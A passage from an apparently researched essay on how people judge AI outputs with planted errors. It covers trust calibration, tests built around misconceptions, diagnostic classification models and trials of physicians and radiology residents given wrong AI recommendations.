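Those averages don't show how confidence changes as people gain experience with a system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For each question, people decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the outcome.

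One group saw normal answers throughout. A second group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong answers with a confidence of 70–100%, then 45 normal ones. After the wrong answers, the second group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 89%. A third group saw five correct answers with very low confidence in place of the five wrong ones, which reduced their bets less.

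The researchers also varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet afterwards, up to question 40 | Judged correctly | Average bet after question 40 | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 92% | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 87% | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 86% | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 72% | 5.8¢ | 84% |

After five or nine such errors, people's judgments improved again late in the session, but their bets hardly rose. It is uncertain how far the judgments fell, because the figures for five errors here are better than the 78% in the main comparison. When only the mathematics questions or only the trivia questions had confidently wrong answers, people bet less on both kinds, though the drop was larger for the affected kind.

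The smaller bets may have been reasonable, since nobody told people that the bad patch was over. Bets are also a rough measure of confidence. Gains and losses were symmetrical, so anyone who thought she was probably right would have earned the most on average by betting the full 10 cents. People who bet 5 cents were partly being cautious with money.

The normal answers that Dhuliawala and colleagues call "calibrated" weren't calibrated in the strict sense. The AI's confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so an answer with 60% confidence was always correct. These rules imply an ECE of about 0.27 but almost perfect discrimination. Someone who accepted every answer with at least 45% confidence would have been right 91% of the time, about as often as the group that saw only normal answers. People can evidently learn to use a badly calibrated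 confidence score if it separates correct answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

People have less chance to learn this without feedback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people to identify photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

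Each of the two experiments had 126 participants, who did ten practice tasks, filled in a trust questionnaire and then did 30 more tasks. In the first experiment they got no feedback. In the second, the researchers told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on each practice task.

| | Average confidence 60% | Average confidence 70% | Average confidence 80% |
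|---|---|---|---|
| **Without feedback** | | | |
| Trust in the AI's answers | 4.99 | 5.17 | 5.22 |
| Advice adopted | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| **With an explanation and feedback** | | | |
| Trust in the AI's answers | 4.42 | 5.01 | 4.42 |
| Advice adopted | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

Without feedback, trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even though the groups followed very different amounts of advice. Only about a quarter of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, so most people in every group seem to have taken the AI's confidence scores at face value, and the similar ratings don't mean the questionnaire failed. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, so it made sense to follow an AI that seemed 80% sure and ignore one that seemed 60% sure.

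With the explanation and feedback, about three-quarters of the people noticed the problem. They then trusted the AI's answers less, even though these were as accurate as before, and they didn't gain significantly more from its advice. Here the questionnaire was informative, because it showed that people's distrust had spread from the confidence scores to the answers themselves. (People weren't randomly assigned between the two experiments, so comparisons between the top and bottom halves of the table are less secure than those within each half.)

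Li and colleagues defined a well-calibrated AI only by its average confidence. An AI that gave 70% confidence for every photo would meet this definition, just as the reader who said 60% for every astronomy answer was perfectly calibrated.

### Recording trust during use

Li and colleagues' questionnaire came between practice and the main tasks, so it missed any later changes. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that records trust after every response. Fifteen people used it for hiring, financial or legal tasks, for a total of 144 recorded steps. At each step they accepted or rejected the response and rated qualities such as its reliability and predictability. The program combined the decision and the ratings into a trust score from 0 to 1, with about 85% of the weight on the decision.

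An observer sometimes secretly prompted the chatbot to give a flawed response. Participants' trust score did not change after 16 of 25 such events. The standard warning to check the output also had little effect. When the program classified participants' trust as too high and showed only this warning, their score stayed the same in 21 of 26 cases.

This recording shows when trust changes, but not whether the change is justified. The program compared people's trust with a score for the chatbot's trustworthiness, which was based on the observer's opinion of how serious each flaw was rather than on a count of correct responses. Participants could also see both scores, which may have influenced the ratings. The method would be more useful with a mixed set of correct and subtly wrong answers, because testers could compare each change in trust with whether the response that caused it was correct.

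### Whether trust in a product is right

When testers choose what share of the answers are wrong, the results don't show whether someone trusts a product too much, even if the testers know which answers are correct. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time in ordinary use, and a tester builds a set in which 40% of its answers are wrong. A user who expects 95% of the answers to be correct will look very overconfident in the test, although her expectation matches the chatbot's accuracy in ordinary use.

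This also affects the probabilities she gives for single answers. An answer with a suspicious detail that is four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones would still have an 83% chance of being correct in ordinary use, but a 27% chance in the set.

The first astronomy reader's ten probabilities show how much the verdict can change. If the wrong answers are given less weight, so that they make up 5% of the total instead of 40%, the same judgments look like this:

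| Stated probability | Share correct in the set | Share correct if 5% were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 97% |
| 70% | 67% | 96% |
| 20% | 33% | 86% |

She was overconfident when she stated 90% in the set, but if 5% of the answers were wrong, she would be underconfident at every level and her ECE would rise from 0.11 to 0.24. This assumes she would state the same probabilities in ordinary use, and she might not.

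Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models, but their test included more low-confidence questions than a random sample would, which probably made the models less accurate than usual. The apparent overconfidence may partly reflect reasonable expectations based on easier questions.

Testers can still use such a set to compare groups that judged the same outputs, for example with and without explanations. They can also report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend directly on the error share. To compare people's stated probabilities with the set's accuracy, they should tell everyone the approximate error share beforehand.

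To find out whether people trust a product the right amount, testers need a separate estimate of its accuracy on the tasks people use it for, not a general benchmark score. Ding and colleagues started the chatbot's trustworthiness score at 0.925, the underlying model's result on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Participants' initial trust scores averaged 0.66, so the program classified all 15 as trusting the chatbot too little before they had seen any responses. But a high score on exam questions doesn't establish how well a chatbot analyses a legal dispute.

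A better method is to draw a random sample of people's real requests, have experts check the answers, and ask the same people how many out of 100 such answers they expect to be correct. If experts find 10 errors in 200 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the product's error rate is 2.4% to 9.0%. Someone who expects 95 correct answers is well within that range, while someone who expects 75 trusts the product too little for these tasks.

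## Inferring misconceptions from patterns of judgment

Two readers who each miss half of the wrong outputs may need different help. One might miss all kinds of errors because she reads too fast, while the other mainly misses errors that come with a citation, because he thinks somebody has checked any answer that cites a source. Testers can discover his belief only if they chose the items with it in mind.

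### Beliefs about AI and beliefs about the subject

Whether a misconception is about AI or about the subject, testers need to work out which wrong verdicts it predicts.

| Belief | Wrong verdict that it predicts |
|---|---|
| If an answer cites a source, somebody has checked it. | Accepts a wrong answer because it has a citation |
| If the result is right, so is the reasoning. | Accepts a faulty calculation that happens to give the right number |
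| An AI that can do hard tasks can do easy ones. | Accepts a wrong sum from a chatbot that has just proved a theorem |
| Summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. | Accepts a wrong answer about summer, flags a correct one about January |
| The far side of the Moon is always dark. | Flags the correct answer that it gets as much sunlight as the near side |

A wrong output can repeat a false belief the reader already has about the subject, or teach her a new one. To tell which, testers need to know what she believed before she saw the output.

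People's own accounts are a good source of beliefs to test. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 adults in the United States in May 2025. One respondent didn't check results because the AI "has access to the entire internet", and another because the answers come from data already on the web, but neither reason makes an answer correct. Other respondents said that the AI had usually been accurate, that they used it only for fun, or that checking would take up the time they wanted to save. These may be good reasons, so not checking is weak evidence of a misconception.

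### Building items around a belief

Testers should start by writing down the suspected misconception as a sentence precise enough to predict the person's verdicts. "He trusts AI too much" is too vague. They then look for answers that someone with the misconception would judge differently from someone without it. If the suspected misconception is that answers with citations are always correct, for example, correct answers with citations are little use, because both people will probably accept them.

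The next step is to cross the cue with correctness, so that the cue (here the citation) appears equally often on correct and wrong answers. Suppose three people each judge 40 answers: ten correct with a citation, ten correct without one, ten wrong with a citation, and ten wrong without one.

| Answers accepted | Correct, no citation | Correct, citation | Wrong, no citation | Wrong, citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
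| Carla | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| David | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Eva | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Carla accepts most answers whether or not they have a citation, so she has a general bias towards accepting answers. David is good at catching errors in answers without a citation, but he accepts three times as many wrong answers when they have one. Eva catches more errors when answers have citations, probably because she opens the sources. If every answer in the set had a citation, Carla and David would have identical scores.

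Ten answers per cell are still too few to be sure about David. The difference between two and six acceptances has a p-value of about 0.17. With twice as many answers and the same rates, it would be about 0.02. Half the participants should also see each wrong answer with a citation and half without one, since otherwise the cited errors might be harder to spot for some other reason.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) shows how testers can turn an all-correct set into a mixed one. Participants first rated the accuracy of ten correct claims about data under three conditions. The researchers then repeated the experiment with errors in four of the ten claims. In some, the chatbot misread a value that the code had calculated correctly, and in others the code skipped a filter.

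Finally, testers ask people for their reasons. An open question ("Why did you accept this answer?") should come before any question that mentions citations, which might lead people to give citations as a reason. Rating scales are less useful for learning people's reasons. In *Plausibility as Failure*, people who rated chatbot answers often confused correctness with relevance, consistency and support from sources. A low rating for "support" may therefore mean only that the answer was badly written.

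### An experiment with explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, varied whether an AI's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources, in every combination. Their 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI that gave four correct and four wrong answers. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including those for wrong answers, and the sources came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Participants could open the sources but could not search the internet themselves.

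| How often people gave the AI's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| AI wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| d′ (calculated) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The d′ for telling correct advice from wrong advice is negative in the first two columns because people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones. The questions came from books of surprising facts, and Kim and colleagues kept only the 12 that fewer than half of the 50 people in a pilot test got right. Many participants therefore probably leaned towards the wrong answer before Theta answered. A false belief about the subject produces this pattern, although with such a small pilot, some questions could have fallen below half by chance.

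Explanations made people agree more with both correct and wrong answers. People also rated the justification about as highly for wrong answers (5.51 out of 7) as for correct ones (5.52). Sources increased agreement with correct answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. If most people thought that somebody had checked every cited answer, we would expect sources to increase agreement with wrong answers too.

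However, the sources were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding the answer. Fake or irrelevant sources would be a harder test of the belief. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't open any and 19.5% when there were no sources. So there is no sign that unopened sources misled people on average, but people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

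Averages can also hide opposite reactions. If half the participants were like David and half like Eva, the group would accept 30% of the wrong answers without citations and 35% of the wrong answers with citations, so citations would seem to make almost no difference. Some participants did write that sources made an answer more credible. But each person saw only one answer of each kind, which is too few to tell who was like David.

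Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which makes the share about half. People gave the AI's wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Since the researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, the difference may partly be due to other features of those three questions. Even so, people usually either missed the contradiction or accepted the answer anyway.

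In an earlier study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as at least a rough account of how it had reached its answers. This belief is also worth testing, because a language model can write a convincing justification for an answer that it reached in some other way or was told to defend, as Theta was with its wrong answers.

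### What people say they check

In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check the AI's results at least sometimes. A quarter mentioned comparing them with other sources.

People checked less than this in the experiment with Theta, where only 39% opened a source even once in four opportunities. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since participants in the experiment had little reason to care about the surprising facts, while survey respondents may have been thinking of important tasks. But people may also overstate how often they check, or check more when someone is watching. In the thinking-aloud study, where a researcher was on the video call, people checked sources about 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online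 experiment.

About 11% of the survey respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works for errors that look wrong, but as Kelley and colleagues point out, it could lead people to skip checking when an output contains only subtle errors. It also doesn't protect against an error that agrees with a person's own misconception. Google and the Ad Council Research Institute conducted the survey, and Google sells the kind of product the survey covered, though I see no reason to think this affected the figures on checking.

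### Right verdicts with flawed reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* tests the belief that a right result means right reasoning. The researchers took 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had an AI model write step-by-step reasoning that led to a verdict. They left some of the reasoning texts intact and inserted one error into each of the others. The error was an omission (a missing step), a contradiction or a hallucination (an invented detail). Each scenario had one version with a correct verdict and one with an incorrect verdict. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the label in a benchmark of moral judgments, though some readers could reasonably dispute those labels.

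Each of the 800 participants saw one version. They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Flagged, correct verdict | Flagged, incorrect verdict | Missed but relied on, correct verdict | Missed but relied on, incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
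| No inserted error | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 42% | 35% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 11% | 14% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 9% | 12% |

The last two columns count people who missed the error and rated their agreement or trust at least 5. When the verdict was correct, this included 42% of the people who saw reasoning with a missing step, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for hallucinations.

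These figures need some caution because they don't match the overall rates elsewhere in the paper, which are 27.5% for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. An average of 42% and 35% can't be 27.5%, and the other two overall rates are also outside the range of the figures they should summarise. In both sets of figures, people relied on reasoning with omissions most often. The flag rates seem more reliable, since their averages roughly match the reported overall rates.

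When the verdict was correct, people flagged far fewer inserted errors, as the belief predicts, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. So a correct verdict made them more reluctant to flag anything, with a criterion 0.8 to 1.0 higher. It doesn't seem to have made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning, since d′ was about 1.3 for omissions, 1.9 for contradictions and 1.8 for hallucinations, compared with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.4 when the verdict was incorrect. The higher d′ is uncertain, because the false-alarm rate of 4% probably comes from only about four people.

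Some of the extra flags for incorrect verdicts may not be mistakes either. Someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has good reason to suspect the reasoning behind it, even if the researchers inserted no error.

Missing steps are a special case because, as the researchers acknowledge, a reader may notice the gap but consider the step too obvious to need stating. Testers could find out whether she did by asking her to supply the step. Omissions also deserve attention because they were the most common error in the researchers' sample of unaltered AI reasoning, where an AI judge found them in roughly 56–68% of the explanations.

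The researchers also varied the tone of the explanations. People flagged 50% of those with cautious wording, 47% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, although their trust ratings hardly differed. These rates seem to include explanations without an inserted error, because they average 46%, close to the 48% flagged across all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% flagged across the three flawed kinds. The paper describes the result as a fall in error detection, but confident wording may have made people less ready to flag any explanation, with or without an inserted error.

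Since each person judged only one explanation, the study can show how groups judge explanations but not whether any individual believes that right results come from right reasoning. To test for that belief, each person would have to judge several items in every cell of the table.

### From one success to the next task

People often see an AI do one thing well, infer what else it can do, and choose tasks for it on that basis. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls the pattern of these inferences the human generalization function. The researchers collected examples of how people's beliefs about an AI's abilities change after they see its answer to one question, and found the changes predictable. When mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people choose for them.

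Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses ten. People notice that a weaker model often makes mistakes, so they give it only 50 easy questions. It gets 49 right and scores 39. They are more impressed by a stronger model, so they give it 80 questions. It gets 72 right and 8 wrong, so it scores −8. The stronger model is more capable, but people are worse at predicting where it will fail.

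Testers can check for this misconception by showing half the participants a correct solution to a hard problem and the other half a correct solution to an easy one. Everyone then judges the same simple answers, half of them wrong. If the first group accepts more of the wrong answers, the impressive solution misled them. The researchers studied only inferences from a single question and only the average pattern across people, so their results can't show who generalizes badly or how people revise their views after seeing both successes and failures.

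### Concept inventories and two-tier questions

Teachers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In a concept inventory, a type of test, the wrong options come from common misconceptions, so a student's choice of wrong answer suggests which misconception they hold. The best-known example is the Force Concept Inventory in physics. According to *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), its designers wanted to reveal stable misunderstandings through the pattern of students' wrong answers, not just the number. Testers can apply this method to AI outputs by planting errors that match the wrong options in an existing inventory.

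A two-tier question asks for an answer and then for the reason. In a mixed set, the answer is the person's verdict on whether an AI output is correct. For example, a person might first judge a chatbot's claim that summers are warm because the Earth is then closer to the Sun, and then explain that judgment.

| Verdict | Reason | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | "We're nearer the Sun in summer." | Has the misconception |
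| Accepts | "It sounded right." | Doesn't know, or didn't think about it |
| Flags | "It's because the Earth's axis is tilted." | Understands the cause |
| Flags | "The Sun burns hotter in summer." | Has a different misconception |

A reader can judge an answer correctly and still hold a misconception. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) examines the same problem in mathematics lessons, where right answers can hide misconceptions. Nearly all its evidence comes from two of its 15 questions, and students have not yet tried the follow-up questions that the researchers generated.

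Some versions also have people rate their confidence, once overall in three-tier tests and separately for the answer and the reason in four-tier tests. *Addressing misconceptions in university physics* (2024) cites such tests on topics from heat to geometrical optics. Someone who is sure of a wrong reason probably has a misconception, while someone who is unsure of it may only be guessing.

### A model that looks for beliefs

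Patterns are hard to read by eye when there are several beliefs and dozens of items, but diagnostic classification models can analyze them systematically. According to *Modification Indices for Diagnostic Classification Models* (2020), these models estimate which of a fixed list of skills or attributes each person has, whereas traditional models give one overall measure of ability.

The testers begin with a table, called a Q-matrix, that lists the attributes that matter for each item. In the widely used DINA model, the attributes are skills, and a person needs every skill listed for an item to answer it correctly. The model allows for slips (wrong answers from people who have the skills) and guesses (right answers from people who don't). *Mechanics Cognitive Diagnostic* (2026) uses DINA to find out which learning objectives physics students have mastered.

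The mirror-image DINO model suits misconceptions better, because any one of the listed attributes is enough to produce the response. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) describes the model as common in psychiatric assessment, where any one of several disorders may explain a symptom. In a mixed set, the attributes are false beliefs and the symptom is a wrong verdict.

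| Wrong answer | Belief about summer | Belief about citations |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, no citation | Yes | No |
| Neptune, with citation | No | Yes |
| Summer, with citation | Yes | Yes |
| Neptune, no citation | No | No |

The model predicts that a person with either belief will accept the third answer, and that a person with neither will flag all four, apart from chance mistakes.

Suppose 30% of people have the belief about summer. Those who do give the predicted wrong verdict on 80% of the relevant items, and everyone else does so on 20%. After one predicted wrong verdict, the probability that a person has the belief rises from 30% to 63%. After four such verdicts on five items, it is 96%, but after three out of five, it is only 63%, the same as after a single wrong verdict. Five items per belief are therefore enough for a reasonable diagnosis only if the person answers consistently.

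The results depend on the quality of the Q-matrix. If the set contained only the third answer and others like it, nobody could tell which belief was responsible. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) describes a similar failure in a well-known test on subtracting fractions, in which the DINA model often classified students who got everything wrong as having most of the skills. Testers can partly avoid this problem by including items that involve only one belief.

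Testers should also check how reliably the model classifies people. *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) treats a classification accuracy above 0.8 as acceptable and 0.9 or more as high. But the model sorts people by whatever beliefs the testers put into the table, so a good fit doesn't prove that anyone holds a belief as the testers worded it.

### What people learn from wrong answers

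A mixed set may also give people false beliefs. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), learners studied with a chatbot that sometimes made mistakes. They were offered a reward for reporting errors and could check the answers, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News, the Stevens Institute of Technology's news service. On the practice problems affected by chatbot errors, their average accuracy was 25–30%, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors.

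The gap is large, but we can't tell from practice scores alone whether people came to believe the wrong answers or just copied them. Testers can find out by asking a new question later, without the AI. If someone read that the far side of the Moon gets much less sunlight than the near side, testers could ask her a week later whether solar panels would produce less electricity there. If she answers yes, and people who saw the correct version answer no, she has come to believe the false claim.

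The comparison groups matter too. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Pardos, 2025) compares erroneous feedback from a mathematics tutor with no feedback, measuring learning gain and confusion. This tests whether a tutor that makes mistakes is worse than no tutor. A third group with only correct feedback would isolate the effect of the errors. Without it, other effects of using AI are easy to mistake for the effect of its errors. KQED, a US public broadcaster, describes a school trial in which ChatGPT used the wrong method on 42% of mathematics problems. The researchers mainly blamed students' poor learning on their habit of asking for the answer instead of solving the problem, but thought the errors might also have contributed.

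People can learn an AI's bias as well as its false statements. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who classified samples with help from a biased AI learned less of its bias when they were warned. Even without the warning, 81.6% of people noticed errors, compared with 93% of those warned, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong. Shorter answers may also help. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, learners caught more logical errors when the chatbot wrote less. A chatbot that always sounded uncertain led fewer people to adopt wrong answers, but its effects on learning were mixed.

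Tutoring errors will mostly be rarer in real courses than in these experiments. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, found errors in about 7% of 2,389 feedback messages that an old version of GPT-4 wrote for a statistics exam, even though the model had the correct solutions. They worry that convincing errors could teach students wrong concepts without anyone noticing, but they didn't measure what the students learned.

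The way testers produce errors can also teach people something false about AI. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots. When another model rated the instructions as poor, the system secretly replaced the chatbot's replies with fluent but wrong ones. It stopped once the instructions were good enough. A child could easily conclude that a well-instructed chatbot makes no mistakes.

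Testers should therefore measure beliefs about the subject separately from beliefs about AI. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, people read a misleading AI-generated article about economics, then responded to seven statements about its claims and eight about trust in AI-generated content. After the test, testers should give everyone the correct answers.

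### Haste, ignorance and sensible rules

The same wrong verdicts can have several causes. Suppose a person accepts most of the wrong answers that have citations. She may think somebody has checked them, but she may also be in a hurry, know nothing about the subject, or be following a rule that usually works. A few extra test items can help distinguish these causes.

| Possible cause | Extra items | What to expect if this is the cause |
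|---|---|---|
| False belief about citations | Wrong answers that cite an obviously unrelated page | She accepts them and mentions the citation |
| Haste | Glaring errors, with and without citations | She misses them either way, and answers quickly |
| Ignorance of the subject | The same questions without AI, with a confidence rating | She can't answer them, and citations sway her only on topics she doesn't know |
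| Sensible rule of thumb | "How many of 100 cited answers are correct?" | Her estimate is close to the true figure |

Haste has long been a concern with concept inventories, and *Investigating students seriousness during selected conceptual inventory surveys* (2019) is about how seriously students take them. Excluding the fastest participants helps a little. In *Critical or Compliant?*, detection rates stayed stable when the fastest participants were excluded, so haste is a less likely explanation for the missed errors. But a person can spend several minutes on a page without reading it carefully, so whether they catch glaring errors is a better check than time alone.

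Matched pairs are especially useful for inferring beliefs about the subject. Someone who thinks the far side of the Moon is always dark will accept the wrong version of the answer about sunlight and flag the correct one. A hasty person will probably accept whichever version she sees, and someone who knows nothing about the Moon will accept the two versions about equally often. No participant should see both versions of an answer, so testers need several pairs on the same belief, showing each participant the correct version from some pairs and the wrong version from others.

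Rules of thumb are harder to judge, because crossing a cue with correctness removes the cue's normal value. If 95% of a chatbot's cited answers are correct in ordinary use, but only 80% of its other answers are, it makes sense to be less suspicious of the cited ones. In a crossed set, half of each kind might be wrong, and a person who follows this rule will seem to be misled by citations. As with trust in a product, testers need to know how accurate the chatbot's cited answers are in ordinary use before they call her belief false.

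## Trials with professionals and transfer to ordinary work

Most participants in the experiments so far judged material from outside their own jobs. Professionals know more about the material they judge at work, and their mistakes can hurt people. Researchers have therefore tested physicians, radiology residents and business researchers on tasks that resemble their daily work.

### Three planted errors in six cases

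In the summer of 2025, researchers in Lahore tested 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, or ignore it and use ordinary reference material.

The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to a group where three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. The other half could open recommendations without planted errors. According to the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, for the diagnosis they thought most likely, and for sensible next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group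 they came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

| | No planted errors | Planted errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

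If the planted errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in each altered case. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those physicians, their scores fell by about 40 points per altered case.

The trial measures how much harm the errors did, not how well each physician could tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. The error-free group had no planted errors to detect, and even the difference between the groups depends on more than detection. Suppose a physician scores 75% on a case when working alone, 90% if she follows a correct recommendation and 45% if she follows a wrong one.

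| Physician | Score with no errors | Score with half the recommendations wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 90% | 67.5% | 22.5 points |
| Follows only the correct ones | 90% | 82.5% | 7.5 points |
| Never opens a recommendation | 75% | 75% | 0 |

The second physician detects every error but still loses 7.5 points because she gets no useful help in three cases. The third loses no points despite detecting no errors. Many different mixes of these physicians could produce a 14-point drop.

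A third group without AI would have let the researchers separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of good advice. They could also have asked the physicians to judge each recommendation, although three wrong ones are too few to rank individual physicians. Because every physician had taken the 20-hour course, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it didn't fully protect them from wrong advice.

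### Residents and a wrong cancer risk

Radiology residents in Ankara took a similar test with more errors per person. For *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 Turbo write 15 breast-imaging cases, which two radiologists checked and edited. Each case was a text report without images and came with an AI estimate of cancer risk.

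The researchers made two versions of every case, one with a correct AI estimate and one with an estimate off by 33 to 80 percentage points. They divided the versions between two forms so that none of the 20 residents saw the same case twice. Residents classified each case on the BI-RADS scale, recommended a next step, such as a biopsy, and rated their confidence in the AI estimate from 1 to 5.

| | Correct estimate | Wrong estimate |
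|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: correct recommendation | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: correct recommendation | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early-stage residents: median confidence in the estimate | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents: median confidence in the estimate | 5 | 1 |

For cancerous cases, early-stage residents made the correct recommendation in 23 of 25 judgments when the AI's estimate was correct and in 12 of 25 when it was wrong. Their confidence ratings suggest that they often sensed a problem. When residents classified a case correctly despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% of their recommendations still followed the estimate. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues say the residents changed their recommendations to fit the AI, but nobody recorded a recommendation before the residents saw the estimate.

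This study also lacks a group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from correct estimates helping and how much from wrong ones doing harm. If early-stage residents would have made the correct recommendation in 60% of cases by themselves, the correct estimates added 17 points and the wrong ones took away 15. If they would have done so in 75% of cases, harm from the wrong estimates accounts for nearly the whole gap.

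The advanced residents did far better than the very experienced radiologists in the earlier mammography study, who rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Much of this is probably because the residents read text reports instead of images. A report already describes the lump, so a resident who knows the guidelines can see that a low risk doesn't fit, while on a mammogram she would first have to find the lump. The groups were also very small, with ten people each. The claim that only training level mattered is based on a regression that apparently includes all 300 judgments, although only the 150 with a wrong estimate could show automation bias.

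### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in a follow-up to the Lahore trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. This time both groups could open the same recommendations, so a difference between the groups measures the effect of the remedy.

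One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a percentage rating with a red, orange or green light for each recommendation, and ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. If that accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 80% would average about 88% and turn the light red, even though each model's confidence was at least 80%.

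Physicians in the second group may have read the recommendations more critically, or they may only have distrusted any that had a red light. The overall gain of 7.6 points is compatible with both explanations. Separate scores for correct and wrong recommendations would help a little to tell which is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports such scores for a different aid, which showed people a model's two most likely answers. The gain was 17.4 points on items the model had answered correctly, but only 5.3 points, which was not significant, on items it had answered wrongly.

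Physicians who see the traffic light may catch more wrong recommendations because their judgment has improved or because they are following the light. Testers could separate these causes by varying the light's colour independently of correctness, as they can with citations, so that some wrong recommendations appear with a green light. If physicians with the light still caught more of these errors than physicians without it, their judgment would have improved, but if they caught fewer, they were following the light.

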